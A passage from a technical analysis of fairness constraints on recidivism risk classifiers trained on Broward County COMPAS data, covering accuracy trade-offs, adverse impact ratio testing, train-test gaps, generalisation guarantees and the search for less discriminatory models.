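| Estimated ratio | Accuracy | Loss per 0.10 of ratio since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
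| 0.65 | 66.4% | |
| 0.88 | 66.1% | 0.1 points |
| 0.98 | 65.6% | 0.5 points |
| 1.00 | 65.4% | 1 point |

The differences amount to only a few people per test set, and discarding models based on their test results favours those that scored well by chance. Taken alone, this is weak evidence that the trade-off steepens, though it is consistent with the 9 per cent rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated at full parity.

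In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) proves a related result for constraints on error rates. Xu measures performance by mutual information, which is how much a prediction reveals about the outcome, and allows the final classifier to choose between models at random. Each further equal reduction in disparity then lowers performance by at least as much as the one before. Choosing randomly between two models can get arbitrarily close to any point on the curve of best achievable performance at each level of disparity. Without randomization, this curve may have steps and flat stretches.

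A developer can use the theorem to spot an unreliable trade-off curve. If the accuracy loss from an error-rate constraint seems to level off near equality, the likely causes are sampling noise, a weak training method or a lack of random mixing. Under a bound on the adverse impact ratio, the loss can actually level off, as in the perfect predictor example.

### Why the results differ

All these figures come from one county's records, so the disagreements must come from researchers' choices, not differences between places. One factor is how much disparity the unconstrained model had. In Narla's experiment, the random forest began with a gap of 0.202 and the logistic regression with 0.385 on the same test set, so a constraint had less disparity to remove from the random forest. The choice of groups also matters. Some researchers compared Black with white defendants, others compared Black defendants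 with everyone else, and Narla used six groups.

The choice of features affects both the initial gap between groups and how much accuracy is lost in closing it, as Lin and Booth show with two simulations. When the strongest predictor also revealed group membership, raising the penalty increased the error rate from about 0.10 to as much as 0.30. When the strongest predictor was unrelated to group, the error rate stayed between about 0.18 and 0.25 over the same range of penalties. Criminal history in Broward County is closer to the first case. Adding more features of that kind may make the unconstrained model more accurate but also make accuracy fall faster as the constraint tightens.

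The choice of threshold can make performance appear to fall when it hasn't, as may have happened when Narla switched to balanced accuracy. Using separate thresholds for each group can also lower accuracy without changing AUC, so a study that reports only AUC would miss the loss.

The experiments also narrowed the gaps by different amounts. Lin and Booth's model with recorded race still had a gap of 0.122, while Zafar and colleagues nearly equalised both error rates. If performance falls faster as the gap narrows, a loss of 0.7 of a point from closing part of a gap is little help in estimating the loss from closing the rest.

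The measured drop in accuracy also depends on which model the constrained one is compared with. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used COMPAS as its baseline, with half of the ProPublica records for training and half for testing. It found models with smaller racial disparities than COMPAS and comparable loss on the test data. These models might still be less accurate than the best unconstrained model a developer could train on the same records, so an agency replacing COMPAS and a developer constraining a new model could reasonably report different drops in accuracy for the same classifier.

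## Checking the bound on people outside the training data

A model trained to meet a bound of 0.80 exactly will fall below it on new samples of defendants about half the time, even if nothing went wrong in training, because each sample contains different people. Training often makes the shortfall worse because it tends to select models that look better on the training sample than they really are. The difference between a quantity's value on the training data and its value on people the model has not seen is called the train-test gap. A developer has to allow for this gap before claiming that a model meets a bound.

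### How precisely a test set measures the ratio

Suppose a developer keeps back 30 per cent of the Broward defendants for testing, 1,109 Black and 736 white. The model labels 52 per cent of the Black and 65 per cent of the white defendants low risk, so the ratio is 0.80. Another 1,845 people from the same population would give slightly different rates. The usual confidence interval uses the logarithm of the ratio, because its sampling distribution is closer to a bell curve. Its standard error is

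s = √[(1 − q_B)/(n_B·q_B) + (1 − q_W)/(n_W·q_W)],

where n_B and n_W are now the numbers of people in the test set. In the example, s is √(0.00083 + 0.00073), or about 0.040. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.80·e^(−1.96s) to 0.80·e^(1.96s), which is 0.74 to 0.86. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that comfortably passes the four-fifths rule from one that clearly fails it.

To be 95 per cent confident that the ratio in the whole population is at least τ, the developer needs an observed ratio of at least

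τ·e^(1.645s).

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a shortfall matters. For a τ of 0.80, the observed ratio has to be at least about 0.85 to pass. A model whose true ratio is 0.85 has an even chance of passing, since its observed ratio is as likely to be below 0.85 as above it. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the true ratio has to be about 0.88.

These margins depend heavily on the size of the test set. The table assumes the same group shares as in Broward County and a white low-risk rate of 65 per cent:

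| People in the test set | 95% interval around an observed 0.80 | Observed ratio needed to pass | True ratio needed for an 80% chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,845 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 6,150 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The interval also widens when few people get the favourable label, because q_B and q_W are in the denominators. If the same 1,845 people had low-risk rates of 8 and 10 per cent, the ratio would again be 0.80, but its interval would run from 0.60 to 1.07.

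The margin lowers accuracy. Aiming at 0.88 instead of 0.80 means labelling about 190 more Black defendants low risk across the whole Broward file. In the crude curve drawn from COMPAS's own labels, accuracy fell by one point for each 0.10 increase in the ratio, so this margin would lower it by about 0.8 of a point. The loss could be much smaller with a better method, as the constrained models of Zafar and colleagues lost only about 0.1 of a point per 0.10 over most of that range. A larger test set reduces the margin but leaves fewer people for training, which also lowers accuracy.

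### Why training adds to the shortfall

If a developer trains a model on 4,305 defendants and tests it on the other 1,845, both sets are samples, so the adverse impact ratio can differ between them by chance. With a ratio of 0.80 on the training set, sampling error alone will put the test ratio between 0.73 and 0.88 in 95 per cent of cases. A single test ratio of 0.76 is therefore no evidence that the model overfitted.

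Overfitting the constraint is a separate problem, and it tends to make the ratio lower on new people than on the training people. Suppose two equally accurate models both have a true ratio of 0.78, but on the training people one has a ratio of 0.77 and the other 0.80. Only the second meets the bound, so the training algorithm picks it, and on new people its ratio falls back to about 0.78. A flexible model such as a neural network has a huge number of possible parameter settings, so the algorithm can choose from many that meet the bound only by chance. Accuracy is normally highest at the lowest ratio the bound allows, so the chosen model's training ratio is rarely far enough above the bound to offset the drop.

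Choosing a model from the trade-off curve by its test results also tends to overstate its adverse impact ratio. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, all with a true ratio of 0.80, on the same 1,845 people. If the errors in the observed ratios were independent, the highest observed ratio would average about 0.86, and there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one model reached the passing mark of 0.85. The effect is smaller in practice because the models label the same people, so their errors are correlated. The developer can avoid the problem by choosing one model on a validation set and testing only that one. If the developer tests all 20, raising the passing mark to about 0.89 keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 5 per cent.

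Some apparent train-test gaps arise because the model never met the bound on the training data, a problem that more test data would not fix. Surrogate error or cycling during Lagrangian training can cause it. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) plots a Lagrangian training run with several fairness constraints. Well after accuracy had settled, the model kept moving in and out of compliance, and it violated at least one constraint in 85 per cent of the iterations shown.

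### Evidence from recidivism data and hiring

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the train-test gap directly on the COMPAS data. They trained neural networks with no fairness penalty and with three different penalties, at several training-set sizes, and computed the difference between the groups' average predictions on the training and test sets. Each point in their results averages 1,050 training runs. Every method had a larger disparity on the test data than on the training data, especially with small training sets. Compared with training without a penalty, some penalties narrowed this gap slightly, while others widened it and in some cases doubled it.

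That comparison measured the difference in rates between men and women, not the adverse impact ratio by race. A penalty can also double the gap between training and test disparity while still bringing the model closer to parity. Suppose plain training gives a disparity of 0.20 on the training data and 0.21 on the test data, while a penalised model gives 0.02 and 0.04. The penalised model has twice the gap, but its test disparity is much lower. However, a developer who reported only its training disparity would understate its test disparity by half.

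Laakom and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gap. It grows with the amount of information the finished model carries about the particular people in its training set, and with the quantity 1/(n_0 + 2) + 1/(n_1 + 2), where n_0 and n_1 are the sizes of the two groups. For a given total, this quantity is smallest when the groups are equal. They therefore tried filling half of every training batch from each group. These are the test disparities by race, with ordinary and then balanced batches:

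| Penalty on | 250 training people | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average predictions | 0.053 → 0.045 | 0.026 → 0.011 | 0.017 → 0.005 |
| General statistical dependence (HSIC) | 0.088 → 0.069 | 0.062 → 0.027 | 0.055 → 0.016 |
| Mutual information (Prejudice Remover) | 0.159 → 0.144 | 0.154 → 0.147 | 0.151 → 0.142 |

Balancing helped every time and is very easy to try. The paper describes the improvement as an order of magnitude, which is about right for the disparity by sex under the first two penalties with the largest training sets. The disparity by race fell to about a third of its earlier level under those two penalties and hardly changed under the last one.

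The theory probably doesn't explain the improvement by race. With Broward's shares of roughly 60 and 40 per cent, the group-size quantity is only about 4 per cent above its minimum, far too little to account for a threefold reduction. Balanced batches may instead make the penalty work better during training. Sampling error also affects the table. Because the measure is an absolute difference, even a model with equal true rates has a positive disparity on a finite test set. With ordinary batches, the disparity in the top row falls by a factor of 3.1 as the sample grows tenfold, close to the factor of 3.2 expected from sampling error alone.

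In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2019) tested a range of fairness methods on repeated random splits of several datasets, including ProPublica's. They found that the methods were sensitive to which people were in the training set, and suggested that fairness interventions may be more brittle than researchers had thought. A ratio from one split is therefore weak evidence about a method, even when the method also does well on accuracy in that split. Retraining can also change individual defendants' labels without changing the ratio.

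Personnel psychologists found the same problem in hiring, where an employer can weight several test scores to get the best trade-off between predicted job performance and diversity. In *Diversity Shrinkage*, Song, Wee and Newman (2017) simulated applying those weights to new applicants and found that part of the diversity gain disappeared. The loss was sizeable for combinations of cognitive and non-cognitive tests when the original sample had 500 people or fewer, but usually negligible for combinations of cognitive subtests when it had at least 100. The loss was larger when the gain in the original sample was large. With original samples of at least 100 people, the optimised weights still typically did better on new applicants than equal weights. The pattern suggests that developers of recidivism classifiers have most reason to doubt the points on the trade-off curve that most improve the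 adverse impact ratio.

A significance test does not show whether a model meets a bound. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, divided National Institute of Justice data into 250 parts, then repeatedly trained four kinds of model on 249 parts and tested them on the remaining one. White people received the low-risk label more often than Black people by 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the kind of model, and all four gaps were highly significant. But even the largest gap gives a ratio below 0.80 only if fewer than 32 per cent of white people receive the label. The tests also provide little information about how the gap would vary with new training data, because any two models of the same kind shared 248 of their 249 training parts.

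### Using separate data to enforce the constraint

Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, asked whether a classifier trained to an 80 per cent parity rule would still satisfy it at evaluation. Their answer was "not quite", and their remedy was to enforce the rule on people whom the algorithm does not use to fit the model. For a bound on the adverse impact ratio, it works like this:

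1. Divide the training data at random into a fitting half and a constraint half.
2. Update the model on the fitting half, as in ordinary Lagrangian training with a penalty weight λ.
3. Adjust λ according to the shortfall in the model's real labels on the constraint half.
4. Repeat, then measure the ratio on a third set of people.

A neural network may have thousands of parameters, but the algorithm now adjusts only one number, λ, to the constraint half, which leaves little room for overfitting.

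Cotter and colleagues tested the idea on a problem they designed to cause overfitting. The model had to tell which of two overlapping bell curves a point came from, while correctly identifying at least 97 per cent of the points from one of them. The ordinary method received both halves of the data for both jobs, so neither method had more data. The two-part method consistently came closer to meeting the constraint on test data, but was slightly less accurate. It helped most with the largest neural network and least with a linear model.

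Part of that loss of accuracy comes from meeting the constraint, which the ordinary method violated. The rest comes from fitting the model to half as many people. On real data, including COMPAS, Cotter and colleagues deliberately used neural networks larger than the tasks needed so that the models would overfit. A developer who trains a logistic regression on a handful of features should expect a smaller benefit, and might do better to use all the training data and aim for a slightly higher ratio.

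The formal guarantee is too loose to replace a final test. The theorem limits the difference between the shortfall on the constraint half and the shortfall in the population, whatever the size of the model. With about 2,150 people in the constraint half, one constraint and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is roughly 0.2 on the scale of q_B − τ·q_W. Testing one finished model on the same number of new people gives an ordinary confidence margin of about 0.03. The theorem also covers only idealised versions of the algorithm, not the simpler ones used in the experiments.

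For a classifier that may use race, an older approach is simpler. Cotter and colleagues credit Woodworth and colleagues (2017) with training a complicated model on one dataset, then learning a simple correction on another to equalise error rates. A developer can bound the ratio in a similar way, by training the score on one part of the data and setting the two groups' thresholds on the other, so that the second part determines only two numbers.

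### A safety test the model can fail

None of these steps stops a developer from releasing a model that misses the bound. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) introduces algorithms, called Seldonian, that return a model only if it passes a safety test. The user specifies the constraint and the largest acceptable probability of violating it, say 5 per cent. The algorithm sets aside part of the data for the test and uses the rest to find a candidate model that is predicted to pass. If the test shows with 95 per cent confidence that the candidate meets the constraint, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

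With 1,845 people in the safety test, a candidate again needs a true ratio of about 0.88 to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, so the search has to target a ratio well above the bound.

The margin also depends on the statistical test. The passing mark of 0.85 relies on the bell-curve approximation, which is good for samples of this size but not exact. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and holds for any sample size. If the developer uses it to limit each group's rate separately, the passing mark rises to about 0.92. That increase would be hard to justify with groups of several hundred people, because the error it removes is small.

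The guarantee also holds only if the developer uses the safety data once. Adjusting the model after a failure and retesting it on the same people gives it another chance to pass by luck.

Reporting no solution is not always the cautious choice. If a court already uses a tool with a ratio of 0.63, rejecting a replacement with an observed ratio of 0.83 leaves the worse tool in place. The developer should also test whether the new model improves on the old one, which usually takes less data than proving that the new model's ratio is at least 0.80.

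### Guarantees computed from the training data

A PAC-Bayesian bound avoids setting data aside. The name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayesian statistics. The developer chooses a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, and training turns it into another distribution. The further training moves the distribution, the more the model could have fitted the particular sample, and the looser the guarantee becomes. For a group of m people, the bound requires

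kl(training rate ‖ true rate) ≤ (1/m)·[KL + ln(2√m/δ)],

where kl measures the distance between the two rates, KL measures how far training moved the distribution, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Solving for the true rate gives a highest and a lowest value for each group. The largest possible gap is the highest value for one group minus the lowest for the other.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, trained models to minimise a mixture of two such guarantees, one on the error rate and one on the gap between groups. Their models are weighted votes among simple rules, each of which compares one feature with a cut-off. The stochastic version draws its weights at random for each prediction, while the deterministic version always uses the same weights. On 5,278 people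 in the COMPAS data, with white and non-white defendants as the groups, they report these averages over five runs:

| Model | Gap guaranteed | Gap on test data | Error guaranteed | Error on test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic | At most 11.5 points | 2.1 points | At most 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Deterministic | At most 27.1 points | 17.0 points | At most 40.3% | 36.3% |

The guarantees held, but neither model would be much use to someone imposing a four-fifths bound. The stochastic model makes more errors than labelling everybody low risk, which would be wrong for about 47 per cent of these people. Bastian and colleagues selected models by their fairness guarantee, which favours models that guess almost at random. The deterministic model predicts better, but if 65 per cent of white defendants are labelled low risk, a gap of 27 points allows a ratio as low as 0.58. Its test error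 is identical for all three fairness measures and for both race and sex, which suggests that the fairness part of the objective had little influence on the model.

An ordinary test set gives a tighter bound here. Bastian and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, about 1,050 people. For a sample that size, the one-sided 95 per cent margin is about 5 points, so the observed gap of 17 points would support an upper limit of about 22 points instead of 27. PAC-Bayesian bounds may be worth using when data are too scarce to hold any out, but they are also loosest then.

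Randomised models need a further check. Bastian and colleagues describe two classifiers, one that favours everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and another that does the reverse. Choosing between them with a coin toss gives both groups equal rates on average. But if a court tossed the coin once and used the chosen classifier for a year, it would favour only one group all year, even though the two groups' expected rates were equal before the toss.

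### The AUC gap is a separate quantity

AUC has its own train-test gap, which need not move with the gap in the ratio. AUC falls on new people when the model has learned accidental patterns in who was arrested again. The ratio does not use those outcomes, so the limit that Laakom and colleagues derived for demographic parity involves only people's features and group membership. A model could therefore keep its AUC on new people but miss the bound, or meet the bound but rank people much worse than it did in training.

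For a test set of 1,845 people and an AUC of 0.72, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.70 to 0.74. A developer who tested the constrained and unconstrained models on different people could not reliably distinguish the AUC losses of 0.01 to 0.02 in the COMPAS experiments from sampling error. Testing both models on the same people is far more precise, because an unusually hard test set lowers both AUCs. If the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.9 across test sets, the standard error of their difference is about 0.005.

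The loss in AUC from the bound should be measured on test data, as the difference between the unconstrained and constrained models. Suppose the unconstrained model scores 0.76 in training and 0.72 on the test data, and the constrained model scores 0.73 and 0.71. The loss is 0.03 on the training data but only 0.01 on new people, because part of what the constraint removed was overfitting. Comparing the unconstrained training AUC with the constrained test AUC would give 0.05, most of which isn't caused by the bound.

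### Other years and other places

The intervals and guarantees above assume that new people come from the same population as the training data. A random split of the Broward file satisfies this assumption because both parts contain people scored in 2013 and 2014, so testing on it cannot show how the model would do in a later year or another county. If changes in policing lowered the Black low-risk rate from 52 to 48 per cent and left the white rate at 65, the ratio would drop from 0.80 to 0.74. This drop would not show up in a test set from the old population, even a larger one.

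A developer can check whether the population has changed over time by training the classifier on people scored in 2013, testing it on people scored in 2014, and comparing the result with a random split of the same size. If the adverse impact ratio falls more between training and test data in the split by year than in the random split, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the population has probably changed. The developer can check for differences between places by testing on another county's records. Neither test can detect later changes, so the developer also needs to keep checking after release.

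The ratio is easier to monitor than accuracy or AUC. It requires only the model's labels and each person's race, so an agency can compute it as soon as it has scored enough people, without waiting two years to see who is arrested again. Each month, Broward County scored roughly 400 Black and white defendants before trial, so it would take four to five months to score 1,845 people. Even with that many people, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 would be only about two standard errors. An agency that checked every month would see the ratio move by more than 0.06 by chance, so it should combine several months of data before deciding that the model has drifted.

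## Whether the measured cost is unavoidable

Suppose a developer trains a model at τ = 0.80 and finds on new people that the bound lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Another training method might have lost only half a point, in which case most of the loss came from the method and not from the bound. To judge how much of a loss is avoidable, a developer has to keep three trade-off curves apart:

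| Curve | What it shows | What could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method's curve | The best results one training method reached | A better method, more tuning, more training data |
| Model-class curve | The best results possible for one kind of model, such as logistic regression, with the given features | A more flexible kind of model |
| Feature limit | The best results possible for any classifier that uses the given features | More informative features |

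On the whole population, a method's curve cannot rise above the model-class curve, which cannot rise above the feature limit. Race counts as a feature here, so the limit for a group-aware classifier is at least as high as for a group-blind one. The COMPAS experiments described so far all produced curves for particular methods, so the accuracy losses in those experiments may be larger than necessary.

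### Comparing methods on equal terms

The simplest fairness method is to train an ordinary model and then set a separate threshold for each group. Many researchers have proposed more elaborate methods and reported that these lose less accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) checked such claims by training 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from US census surveys. On each census dataset, they tested four ordinary kinds of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods. This gave 20 setups, and they trained 50 versions of each with random settings.

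"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons contained two errors. First, the competing methods used different underlying models, so a method could look better because its model predicted better. Second, researchers usually required group-specific thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, but allowed the competing methods to leave a small gap between groups.

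Cruz and Hardt correct the first error by "unprocessing" each constrained model. They keep its scores and choose new group thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose an ordinary model is 78 per cent accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, and a constrained model is 76 per cent accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both counts. If the constrained model reaches only 77 per cent after unprocessing, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's, and adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds to a 5-point gap will probably give more than 76 per cent accuracy. They correct the second error with a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

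On every dataset, they took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its thresholds to meet a range of permitted gaps. The resulting curve matched or beat every other model on test data, within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. On three of the five census datasets, the chosen model had been trained with a fairness method. In those cases the method helped by producing more accurate scores, perhaps because some fairness methods use far more computing time.

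A claim that one training method beats another is therefore weak unless the two underlying models are about equally accurate without a constraint. The COMPAS results of Zafar and colleagues may also be misleading. Group thresholds lost more accuracy than the covariance method, but they had to equalise both error rates exactly, and allowing a small gap might have removed much of the difference in accuracy.

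Cruz and Hardt tested equal error rates rather than the adverse impact ratio, and they left out COMPAS because of known problems with its data. Their conclusion probably still holds for a group-aware classifier under a bound on the ratio, since using a separate threshold for each group is the best rule in that case if the scores are accurate. Accurate scores are harder to get in Broward County, which has only a few thousand records, while their smallest dataset had 49,000. The finding is also of little use to a developer who cannot use race when labelling people.

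### Adjusting a finished model without race

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, adjust a finished model without using the person's recorded race. They estimate the probability of each race from the other features and compute a bias score, which is the effect of changing a person's label on the gap between groups, divided by the expected loss of accuracy. For a Broward defendant with a high-risk label and risk p, the score is

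[P(Black)/0.60 − P(white)/0.40] / (2p − 1),

where 0.60 and 0.40 are the groups' shares of the data. A high score means that changing the label closes a lot of the gap for little accuracy:

| Risk | Probability of being Black | Effect on the gap | Accuracy lost | Bias score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 8.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| 0.52 | 0.30 | −1.25 | 0.04 | −31 |

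The method changes the first person's label before the second's. It leaves the third person's label unchanged, because changing it would widen the gap. To bound the ratio, the developer would multiply the white term by τ. If everyone's features implied a 60 per cent probability of being Black, every effect would be zero at τ = 1, and no choice of labels based on those features could widen or close the gap.

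For demographic parity, this method amounts to applying Menon and Williamson's group-blind rule to a finished model. Chen and colleagues tested it on COMPAS, income records and celebrity photographs, where it did better than constrained training and was competitive with adjustments that need to know each person's group. A developer who has constrained a model during training should therefore compare it with an ordinary model adjusted after training before calling its loss of accuracy unavoidable.

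Adjusting thresholds after training also lets the developer enforce fairness on people outside the training data. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with Fairlearn's reweighting method, using a decision tree that predicts income. The reweighted tree fitted its training data perfectly, with no gap between groups in the share of high earners it identified, but on test data the gap was 8.8 percentage points. Thresholds chosen on validation data left a test gap of 1.1 points at the same test accuracy, 81 per cent.

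Delaney and colleagues also explain why making a classifier fairer sometimes appears not to reduce its accuracy. Ordinary training usually minimises log-loss, which is calculated from the predicted probabilities, so the labels may not be as accurate as they could be. A search over thresholds can then improve both accuracy and fairness. The extra accuracy comes from tuning the thresholds, which could have improved the unconstrained model too.

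### A ceiling for every classifier

Trying more methods can show that a loss was avoidable. Showing that it was unavoidable requires a ceiling on what any classifier could do. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, compute one from four numbers: the shares of Black recidivists, Black non-recidivists, white recidivists and white non-recidivists that a classifier labels high risk. Its accuracy and the gaps between groups follow directly from these shares. The algorithm works like this:

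1. Find the four shares that give the highest accuracy while meeting the fairness constraint.
2. Check whether any classifier with the available features could produce them.
3. If not, add the inequality that the shares violate most, and solve again.

Without step 2, the answer is close to 100 per cent accuracy at every level of fairness, because the algorithm can allow for a classifier that predicts who will be arrested almost perfectly. The features rule out most such results. If they had no relation to race or later arrest, for instance, all four shares would have to be equal. The inequalities come from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on when one source of information is more useful than another. Each added inequality can only lower the ceiling, so if the algorithm stops early, the ceiling is too high rather than too low, apart from errors in the estimated probabilities.

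The feature limit must therefore lie between the ceiling and the best method's results. On COMPAS, the reweighting method of Agarwal and colleagues and an existing method that adjusts a finished model both came close to the ceiling when they started from a nearly optimal model. Wang and colleagues conclude that testing new methods on this dataset brings diminishing returns.

That is good evidence that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable with these features (age, sex, race, type of charge, number of prior offences and time in jail). But the study constrained error rates and included race as a feature, so its result does not give the limit for a group-blind model with a bound on the adverse impact ratio. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error. A method that nearly reaches the ceiling in that setting may fall well short of it on new defendants.

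### Confidence intervals for the curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, estimate the model-class curve and its uncertainty. They first train one model that takes the weight on the fairness penalty as an extra input, so changing that weight traces the whole curve without retraining. They then use separate data to bound the smallest possible gap between groups at each accuracy.

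Any model, even a badly trained one, sets an upper limit on the smallest possible gap at its level of accuracy. If a model is at least 65 per cent accurate and has a gap of at most 12 points, the smallest possible gap at 65 per cent accuracy cannot exceed 12 points. The lower limit depends on how far the model is from the best one in its class, which is unknown. Taufiq and colleagues estimate that distance by training a few more models, usually two, and lowering the limit if any of them does better. Their method can therefore give firm evidence that a loss was avoidable, but only suggestive evidence that it was not.

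They applied it to 6,172 people in the COMPAS data, comparing Black defendants with everyone else. One model, tested on two random halves of 2,000 people, produced visibly different curves. At accuracies between 62 and 66 per cent, the model looked less fair on one half than on the other. This difference was sampling error, but a reader who thought the curves came from two methods would have concluded that one method was better.

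They also checked the results of other methods against the upper limit for demographic parity:

| Method | Share of results with a larger gap than necessary |
| --- | --- |
| Separately trained models with a sigmoid penalty | 0% |
| Penalty using a smoothed estimate of the score distribution | 0% |
| Training against a second model that tries to guess race | 0% |
| Reweighting (Agarwal and colleagues) | 17% |
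| Penalty with a linear surrogate | 18% |
| Randomised thresholds set after training | 33% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid surrogate | 75% |

The choice of surrogate made a large difference even though the penalties had the same aim. A third of the results from adjusting thresholds after training were also worse than necessary, so the success of that approach in Cruz and Hardt's tests does not guarantee that every version of it will succeed. The methods with zeros may still have been suboptimal, because the limits came from only about 617 people. With a sample that size, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods Taufiq and colleagues use, leaves a margin of 5.5 points on either side of a measured accuracy, so a method that unnecessarily loses one point would usually go undetected.

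The lower limit was less reliable. Under demographic parity, 15 per cent of the results from training against a second model were better than the limit should have allowed. For equal error rates, 80 per cent of the separately trained models are beyond the lower limit in one of the paper's tables, but this contradicts the accompanying text, which says the main model did better than them. The figure is 10 per cent in a second table, which uses another kind of interval.

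### Equally accurate models with less disparity

Two equally accurate models can make their errors on different people. This is called model multiplicity, and it means that one model may have a smaller gap between groups than the other. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, developers can therefore "almost certainly" find a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. The argument comes from disparate-impact law, where a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective alternative would have caused less disparity.

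A less discriminatory model of similar accuracy is guaranteed to exist only while the current model falls short of the best accuracy its features allow. Even then, the size of the improvement is not guaranteed. The adverse impact ratio might rise only from 0.63 to 0.64, which may not be enough for a developer who must meet a fixed bound.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show when a model with no disparity can match a given model's performance. If performance means accuracy, their theorem gives a limit of 95.2 per cent for the Broward data, which is the accuracy a perfect predictor would keep if it had to reach parity. Any classifier below that limit, including COMPAS at 65.1 per cent, has an equally accurate alternative with an adverse impact ratio of 1.

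Different base rates alone therefore do not make a loss unavoidable at ordinary levels of accuracy. But the theorem does not give a developer a usable model, because it allows the alternative model to assign labels using outcomes that are already known. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not be able to reach every combination the theorem allows. On COMPAS, the available features limit accuracy to far below 95.2 per cent.

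A better test is to ask how much accuracy each bound would cost a model that already makes the best use of its features. Suppose such a model has COMPAS's low-risk rates, may use race, and has 1 per cent of each group at every percentage point of risk around the threshold. Applying the earlier rule for the two thresholds gives these estimates:

| Bound (τ) | People relabelled | Accuracy lost | Standard error of the loss with 1,845 test people |
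| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 2.6% | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.80 | 6.0% | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 1.00 | 11.5% | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

At a ratio of 0.70, the multiplicity argument is right for practical purposes, since few people would object to losing a tenth of a point of accuracy. At 0.80, it is still plausible if "similar accuracy" allows a loss of half a point. At parity, the model loses more than a point, and searching for other models with the same features will not recover it.

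As the last column shows, the expected loss in accuracy is less than two standard errors even at parity, so a test set of this size would often fail to detect it. Two models may therefore appear "indistinguishable" in accuracy because the test set is small, even if the fairness constraint reduces accuracy.

A less discriminatory model may exist but be hard to find. Laufer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But they showed that a developer who knows the population's distribution can efficiently get arbitrarily close to the lowest disparity, which makes the difficulty of the search a weak reason not to look for a less discriminatory model.

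They then tried a simple search, retraining the same kind of model up to 100 times on random resamples of its training data and keeping the version with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data. On income data, the gap on new people fell by 4.5 percentage points for a decision tree, 1.7 for logistic regression and 1.0 for a random forest. The random forest also performed slightly better, but the logistic regression performed worse. On a small credit dataset with little disparity to begin with, no reduction was statistically significant.

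If retraining did as well in Broward County, a 1.7-point increase in COMPAS's low-risk rate for Black defendants would raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.63 to 0.66, and a 4.5-point increase would raise it to 0.70. Reaching the four-fifths rule's 0.80 would take an 11-point increase. Random retraining could therefore satisfy a loose bound with little or no loss of accuracy, but a developer who needs a ratio of 0.80 or more would have to change the thresholds or constrain the training.

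A proposed alternative also has to work on new people. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that copies the recorded outcomes for everyone in one dataset and gives everyone in another the favourable label. It has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for new people. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by the performance one can reasonably expect in future, rather than by measurements on existing records.

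### What more data or better features would change

More training data brings a method's curve closer to the model-class curve. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks as the training set grows, but the rate they guarantee is at best a halving for every fourfold increase in data. More test data makes the remaining loss easier to detect. In the example above, the test set would need about 18,000 people for the 0.4-point loss at τ = 0.80 to equal two standard errors. Adding more records of the same kind to either set does not raise the feature limit or correct flawed outcome labels.

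Better features can raise that limit, but they do not reduce the accuracy lost at every bound. At parity, the perfect predictor loses 4.8 points and the model in the table loses 1.4, although the perfect predictor is still far more accurate. A developer who adds informative features should therefore compare the accuracy reached at each bound as well as the drop from the unconstrained model, because the drop alone could make a better classifier look worse.

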